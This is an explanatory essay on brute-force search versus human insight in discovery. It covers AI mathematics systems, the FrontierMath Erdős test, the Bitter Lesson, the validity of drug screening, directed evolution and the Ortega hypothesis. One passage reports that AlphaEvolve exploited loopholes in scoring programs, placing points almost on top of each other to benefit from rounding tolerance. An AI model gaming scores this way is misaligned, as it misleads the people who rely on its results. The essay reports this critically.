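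The 6,561 points have 2^6561 subsets, and a million trials can cover only about 2^20 of them. The search was feasible because it considered only sets that a short program can build and the language model generated sensible programs. The method resembles Levin's search through all programs, but with a language model generating the candidates.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, uses stronger language models than FunSearch and can rewrite whole files of code. DeepMind says it needs thousands of proposals rather than millions, though each takes more computing. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. On more than fifty mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about three-quarters of the time and improved on it about a fifth of the time. The results got worse when DeepMind removed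 the selection step or used only a small language model, so both search and knowledge contributed.

Both systems need a score that rewards partial progress. A set of 500 points is closer to the record than a set of 400, so selection can build on it. A half-finished proof has no comparable score. The score also needs to be exact. When the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, it exploited loopholes, for instance by placing points almost on top of each other where the scoring program allowed for rounding errors. It also did poorly on a problem about prime numbers, even with expert hints.

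### The Erdős problems

Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, which a scoring program cannot judge. But a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used Lean to test AI models on 68 open conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. A model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with 72 hours and $300 of computing.

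GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI, the research organisation that ran the test, also gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets. The table covers all attempts.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
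| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures all failed. The total cost was over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the main test. The first two solutions therefore cost about $10,000 each, including failed attempts, and the next three cost nearly $70,000 each. Costs should rise like this when problems differ greatly in difficulty. Apart from the two problems that Astra always solved, about 2 percent of attempts succeeded.

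A model that fails to produce a proof in Lean may still have found the mathematical idea. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the proof took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of the extra length came from a known result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

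Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier system that tried 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. In one of these problems, the word "density" had several possible meanings. The system disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, while a third version remains open.

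By 29 October 2026, people and machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's current results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family settles one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about one problem in eleven.

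Tao has complained that AI companies announce their successes but not their failures. The figure of 4,000 partly addresses this complaint, but OpenAI did not release its prompts or the computing time for each problem. It told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one prompt to a single AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat this as unverified until others can use the model.

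About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warns that the others may contain errors. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes how, the day after the release, OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others, because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. More of the 722 manuscripts may need to be withdrawn, since nobody could have read them all in a day.

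A correct proof may be less original than it looks. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results on problems that it said had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used recently published ideas without proper citation. In those cases, some of the knowledge that shortened the search came from other people's recent work.

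### Truth without understanding

A brute-force proof can show that a theorem is true without explaining why. In *brute-force vs. intuition in math & chess*, Dubuque (1996) complained that the brute-force proof of the four-colour theorem added only "a single bit of information" to mathematics. He contrasted it with Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which matters because other mathematicians can use its methods.

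The four-colour proof has been useful beyond settling the theorem. It made discharging famous, and mathematicians now use the technique on many other colouring problems. Work on the proof also continues to produce results. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) shows that reducible configurations are plentiful as well as unavoidable, which gives a much faster way to colour large maps. But these benefits came mostly from the human part of the argument, and mathematicians learned little from the computer's check of each configuration beyond the answer.

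Dubuque's complaint fits the Pythagorean proof better. Heule and colleagues themselves call such proofs "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view, though they later extracted a partial explanation. Once 2,520 is red, about 2,304 other numbers each have a fixed colour across all valid colourings up to 7,824. Among these, 5,180 and 5,865 are red, and they form a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 must be blue. But 625 and 7,800 are both blue and also form a triple with 7,825, so it must be red. This short argument explains why no valid colouring extends to 7,825, but there is still no short explanation of why those four numbers always have those colours.

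Marc Le Brun, replying to Dubuque, argued that a complicated answer doesn't rule out a simple one that nobody has found yet. He saw exhaustive search as a way to collect examples from which people could later build a theory. FunSearch illustrates this, because its output is a short program that the researchers could read. In one program they noticed a symmetry they hadn't known about, and they used it to narrow the next search and find a better result.

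AI-written proofs should be easier to learn from than a list of cases, because they usually contain an argument. The first Erdős problem in the test is about sets such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n, where n is the size of the set. Astra disproved this with a construction based on matrices. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom restated it using lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this more natural. Adamczewski and Bloom say that the test's solutions have not yet been properly "digested", and the mathematicians who advised OpenAI called its release "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*.

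Some truths may have no explanation short enough for people to follow. Heule and colleagues ask whether their theorem has a human-readable proof, or whether dividing the problem into an enormous number of cases is the best possible approach. They also consider versions with more than two colours. Colouring may eventually become impossible for any number of colours, but the proofs could grow so quickly that no proof in standard mathematics covers every case. No insight could then produce a general proof, and exhaustive search could settle only the smallest cases.

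## Quantity against quality in research

A mathematician with a formal proof checker can test any number of candidate proofs and trust the result. Most researchers have slower and less reliable tests, so they must decide how much effort to put into trying more possibilities and how much into choosing better ones. The histories of fields show how such decisions turned out over decades, but they are weaker evidence than experiments because nobody has repeated a field's history with a different strategy.

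### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for quantity comes from AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of this research that general methods that use a lot of computing eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. He attributes this to the falling price of computing. A researcher's computing power hardly changes during a single project, so adding expert knowledge is the quickest way to improve a program. Over a longer period, far more computing becomes available, and programs that can use it overtake those that rely on expert knowledge.

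Besides chess and Go, Sutton cites speech recognition and computer vision. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Statistical programs that did much more computation beat programs that had been given knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes, and neural networks that learn from examples later replaced them.

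The falling price of computing does not fully explain this pattern. If expert knowledge improves a program as much as 30 times the computing would, and computing power doubles every two years, a program without that knowledge will reach the same level about ten years later. But the expert's program can also run on the faster machines, so it should keep its lead. The other program overtakes it only if the built-in knowledge makes the extra computing harder to use. Sutton thinks it usually does, because such knowledge makes programs more complicated and because researchers who have invested in it neglect the alternatives. The second reason concerns researchers' behavior, so a less stubborn group might avoid that problem.

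Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that can use almost unlimited computing, but only search resembles brute force. A blind search tries candidates and keeps nothing for the next problem, whereas a learning program acquires knowledge by finding patterns in examples. In speech and vision, the winning programs learned from recordings and pictures. Only chess was mainly a victory for search, and Deep Blue also contained a lot of hand-written chess knowledge. Sutton's cases are therefore good evidence that machines can acquire knowledge instead of getting it from experts, but poor evidence that search can do without knowledge.

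The general methods also contain insights. The statistical speech programs used hidden Markov models, which treat a recording as the product of a hidden chain of speech sounds. With 40 possible sounds in each of 100 short slices of a recording, there are 40^100, or about 10^160, possible chains. The model assumes that each sound depends only on the one before it, so at each slice a computer needs to store only the likeliest chain that ends in each sound. It can then find the likeliest chain overall in about 160,000 steps, whereas no computer could ever be fast enough to check every chain.

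### Where the human knowledge went

A week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that people had moved their knowledge to other parts of the system instead of removing it. His main example is the convolutional network, then the standard tool for recognising images. A layer that connects every pixel of a 100-by-100 picture to every pixel of an output of the same size has 100 million adjustable weights. A convolutional layer instead slides one filter across the whole picture, and a 3-by-3 filter has nine weights. The network's designers built in the knowledge that a cat is still a cat if it moves to the left, so the network doesn't have to learn this. Brooks thinks that learning it would take many orders of magnitude more computation.

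He also points out that people choose the rest of the network's design, decide how to train it, and label the training pictures with what they want it to learn. He would judge each method by all the resources it uses, including human ingenuity and electricity.

Sutton had already accepted part of this, since his essay mentions convolution as one of the few ideas that modern vision networks keep. Convolution is also a different kind of knowledge from the rules that failed. It uses the short idea that objects can appear anywhere in the picture, which applies to almost every image, whereas a set of rules for recognising cats would be long and apply only to cats.

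A later experiment showed that enough data can replace even this idea. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) trained transformers, which have much less built-in knowledge of images than convolutional networks, to classify pictures. With about a million training pictures, the transformers did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size. With 300 million, they did as well or better.

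Sutton chose his cases after the winners were known, and people seldom write histories of large computations that led nowhere. Wikipedia's *Bitter lesson* describes a broader study, of 20 years of papers from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, which found "a strong adherence" to the lesson's principles. But papers show which methods researchers adopted, and researchers follow fashions. The article also describes a more direct study, which compared reinforcement-learning methods on the same tasks. General techniques for keeping training stable did much better than improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning.

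### Whether language models confirm the lesson

EconLog's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* counts language models as confirmation of the bitter lesson. Earlier language programs relied on linguistic rules. GPT-3 and its successors instead combine a generic design with enormous amounts of text and computing power, and their performance has depended more on scale than on clever design.

Sutton is less sure. In *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models use massive computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge, since they learn from what people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. In a later conversation, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because internet text let them grow enormously but is finite and will eventually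 hold them back. He also says he never meant that researchers should stop designing clever algorithms, only that the algorithms should improve with more computing.

Patel suggested that imitating people gives a model a useful starting point, because the model then gets some answers right and training can build on those successes, as in the experiments with reinforcement learning. Sutton replied that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and then scaled up, but that in practice this has always turned out badly. AlphaZero is his best example, but most tasks people write about lack the exact rules that let it learn by playing against itself.

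It is hard to say what would count as evidence against Sutton's lesson. If language models keep improving with more computing, that confirms it. If they stall, Sutton can say that they relied too much on human knowledge. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks the more useful question of where the boundary lies between problems that fit the lesson and problems that don't. Researchers in Sutton's cases had two advantages that drug companies lack. They had plenty of examples or could make more with little effort, and they could easily tell whether a program had succeeded.

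### Faster screening and costlier drugs

To find a drug, a company typically tests many molecules against a protein involved in a disease, tries the promising ones in cells and animals, and tests a few in people. The early steps have become much faster. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) repeats figures from a 2012 review that Scannell led. In the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. DNA sequencing has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s, and testing a library of molecules against a protein has become ten times cheaper since the mid-1990s.

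Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug doubled about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, rising nearly 100-fold. The 2012 review called this trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. Drug candidates also became more likely to fail in clinical trials than they had been in the 1970s.

The rise in costs does not prove that faster screening was useless, because costs might have risen even more without it. The 2012 review also attributed the rise to stricter regulators, overspending, and the need for each new drug to beat effective older drugs that are now cheap. But if screening thousands of times as many molecules had improved the choice of candidates as much as people hoped, the improvement should have outweighed these problems.

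Scannell and Bosley explain why it might not have. What matters, they argue, is a test's predictive validity, meaning the correlation between candidates' scores on the test and how well they would do in patients. This is the same idea as the validity coefficient of a test for job applicants. If scores and true quality both follow bell curves, and we measure both in SDs from the average, then picking the highest scorer among n candidates gives

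expected quality = validity × expected highest score among n.

The highest score among 100 candidates is on average 2.51 SDs above the mean, and the highest among 10,000 is 3.85. Picking the top scorer among 100 candidates on a test with a validity of 0.5 therefore yields a candidate 1.25 SDs better than average, while picking the top scorer among 10,000 on a test with a validity of 0.3 yields one only 1.16 SDs better. If one candidate in a hundred is good enough to become a drug, either pick has about an 11 percent chance of being good enough.

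The next table shows how many candidates a company would have to screen to get an expected quality of 1.25 SDs.

| Validity of the test | Candidates needed |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.4 | about 700 |
| 0.3 | about 40,000 |
| 0.2 | about 3 billion |

The number of candidates required grows so fast because the highest score rises very slowly as candidates are added. Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 10,000 raises the highest score by only about 50%, so a modest loss of validity can cancel a very large gain in speed.

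The benefit of testing more candidates is also proportional to the test's validity. Going from 100 to 10,000 candidates improves the expected quality of the pick by 1.2 SDs if the validity is 0.9, but by only 0.13 SDs if it is 0.1. Scannell and Bosley conclude that there is little point in speeding up a poor test, and that companies should improve its validity first.

In their own model, over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 increased the chance that a selected candidate was good more than screening ten times as many candidates did. They also modelled a series of four tests, each passing only scores in the top tenth, when one candidate in ten is good. If all the correlations are 0.9, a company has to screen 22 candidates for each good one it finds, and 91 percent of those that pass are good. If they are 0.3, it has to screen about 739, and 48 percent of those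 that pass are good.

Scannell and Bosley suspect that the average validity of the tests in use has fallen because, once a good test has led to effective treatments for a disease, researchers move on to diseases that lack such a test. For instance, a drug that kills bacteria in a dish will often kill them in a patient, but no mouse gets Alzheimer's disease as people do. They also think that companies have relied too much on tests on single molecules, partly because managers can count how many candidates a laboratory has screened but can only guess at a test's validity.

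The history of medicine offers some support. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers tried relatively few compounds but often observed the effects directly in people. Doctors still find many new uses for drugs, though they can observe only about 1,000 approved ones. Drug approvals also rose from about 2012, which Scannell and Bosley attribute to better tests for particular cancers and for rare diseases with simple genetic causes.

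However, nobody has measured the average validity of drug tests over the decades, so the model shows only that a small fall in validity could explain the rising costs, not that one happened. Companies rarely learn how good a test was until years later, and they never learn what the molecules they rejected would have done. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) compares the search for drugs to looking for oases in a desert, where a test that does not correlate with benefit to patients will probably point the wrong way. *Drug development crisis linked to bad technology choices, experts argue* (2016), an Oxford press release in Medical Xpress, advises funders to look for predictive methods even when these are out of fashion.

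### Directed evolution

Blind trials can work very well when the test measures almost exactly what the researcher wants. The biochemist Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for directed evolution, a way to improve enzymes without knowing which changes will help. Researchers copy an enzyme's gene with random errors and put the copies into bacteria, which make slightly different versions of the enzyme. The researchers test the versions, keep the best and repeat.

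In 1993 Keqin Chen and Arnold applied this method to subtilisin E, an enzyme that breaks down proteins in water but works badly in an industrial solvent. They did not need to predict which changes would help, and after several rounds they had a version with ten changes that was 256 times as efficient as the original in 60 percent solvent.

The test made most of the search unnecessary because it could detect one helpful change at a time. Subtilisin E is a chain of 275 amino acids, and each could be replaced by any of 19 others. There are about 3.5 × 10^30 versions with ten changes, far too many to test, but only 5,225 with one. If each change helps by itself, ten rounds of trying every possible single change take about 52,000 tests.

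Directed evolution is much harder if two changes help only in combination, since there are over 13 million possible pairs. It also needs an enzyme that already works a little, which natural evolution has usually produced through a far longer search. It improves whatever the test measures, so protein engineers say that you get what you screen for. An enzyme maker can test an enzyme in the solvent where it has to work, but a drug company usually has to test a molecule in a dish or an animal when the goal is to help a patient.

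### More researchers for each advance

Governments and companies can also increase quantity by hiring more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with progress in several industries. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. The paper estimates that, across the whole US economy, the growth produced by a given research effort halves about every 13 years.

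This looks like strongly diminishing returns, but that depends on the scale used to measure progress, as with Elo ratings. Bloom and colleagues treat every doubling as the same amount of progress. Economists have good reason to prefer growth rates, since they want to explain why living standards rise by a steady percentage. But a doubling in the 2010s added roughly a million times as many transistors to a chip as a doubling in the early 1970s, so each researcher accounted for far more transistors than before, even if ideas were getting harder to find when progress is measured by growth rates.

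The record also does not show why more effort is needed. Later problems may be harder, but companies may also duplicate each other's work or hire less able people. Another possible reason is that enlarging a group raises its highest ability only slightly. The ablest of a million people chosen at random is on average 4.9 SDs above the mean, and the ablest of ten million is 5.3 SDs above it. Having ten times as many people would therefore raise the highest IQ by only six or seven points, but would provide ten times as many people above any fixed level. Hiring more researchers helps much less if a field depends on its best researcher than if it depends on how many people are good enough.

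More research can also make good work harder to find. Physics Today's *It's all too much* describes a study by Chu and Evans, who found that as a field publishes more papers, researchers have more trouble recognising innovative ones. They suggest that busy readers compare each paper with familiar ideas instead of judging it on its merits. Under the validity formula, this could cancel the benefit of quantity. If a field grows from 100 papers to 10,000 and the validity of readers' judgement falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the paper they pick as best will on average be slightly worse than before. Chu and Evans tested their explanation only with correlations, so other changes in large fields could be responsible.

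### The Ortega hypothesis

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset thought that science advances largely through the work of average scientists. Dixon (1972), in *Shoddy research*, quotes his description of them as "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre". The opposite view, that important work builds mainly on earlier important work, is now called the Newton hypothesis, after Isaac Newton's remark that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants.

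Cole and Cole (1972), in *The Ortega Hypothesis*, tested Ortega's idea by examining the references in the most-cited paper by each of 84 physicists (details in Nintil's *Newton hypothesis*). About 60 percent of the references went to researchers at nine leading departments, which employed 21 percent of physicists. About 70 percent went to winners of at least one award, who made up 26 percent of physicists. Even papers of minor importance relied mostly on the work of a small elite. Cole and Cole tentatively suggested that physics might advance just as fast with far fewer physicists.

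Part of this result is circular, because scientists often get good posts and awards for work that others cite. Cole and Cole also reported that 47 percent of the papers published in a leading physics journal in 1963 received at most one citation in 1966. Dixon concluded that many papers have no influence and that nobody but their authors reads them, but a citation count for a single year can't show that.

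Citations are also an unreliable record of influence. If a famous paper builds on ten obscure ones, later researchers may cite only the famous one. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, found errors copied from paper to paper in the literature on the Ortega hypothesis. This shows that some researchers had cited works without looking at them. Nintil doubts that including the missing citations would change the conclusion, since famous methods often go uncited too.

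A much larger study avoids some of these problems. Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, analysed about 868,000 papers from 2003 in four broad areas of science. In every area, the most-cited 1 percent of papers cited earlier top papers more often than less successful papers did. The difference was large in the life and health sciences and much smaller in the physical and social sciences. To check whether researchers were just citing famous papers, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which had not had time to become famous. The results barely changed.

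This supports the Newton hypothesis as a description of what researchers cite, but it doesn't show that science could do without everyone outside the elite. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that top papers also cite a good deal of middling work, and that nobody knows whether the top papers could have been written without it. Reference lists also leave out technicians and others who make experiments possible. Cole and Cole answered this kind of objection by arguing that less eminent scientists are easier to replace, so science needs their work but not as many of them.

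Changes in hiring offer a better test. American physics departments hired many more new assistant professors in the early 1960s and far fewer afterward. If departments had been hiring the best people first, the share who did useful work should have fallen as hiring grew and risen as it shrank. In *Little science, big science revisited*, Cole and Meyer (1985) found that the share whose work was cited at least once within three years stayed roughly constant, and concluded that the number of physicists who contribute is a linear function of the number who enter. Stephen Cole, who also co-wrote the 1972 paper, thereby withdrew its suggestion that physics could shrink without slowing its progress.

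One citation is a low standard, so we can infer little about great discoveries from this result. According to Nintil, 45 percent of the physicists who started between 1963 and 1965 received no citations in the 11 years the study covered. Hiring only those who would be cited would be cheaper, but the constant share suggests that departments could not identify them beforehand. If departments are poor at predicting which applicants will succeed, they have to hire many physicists to get a few whose work matters, just as a drug company with a poor test has to screen many molecules.
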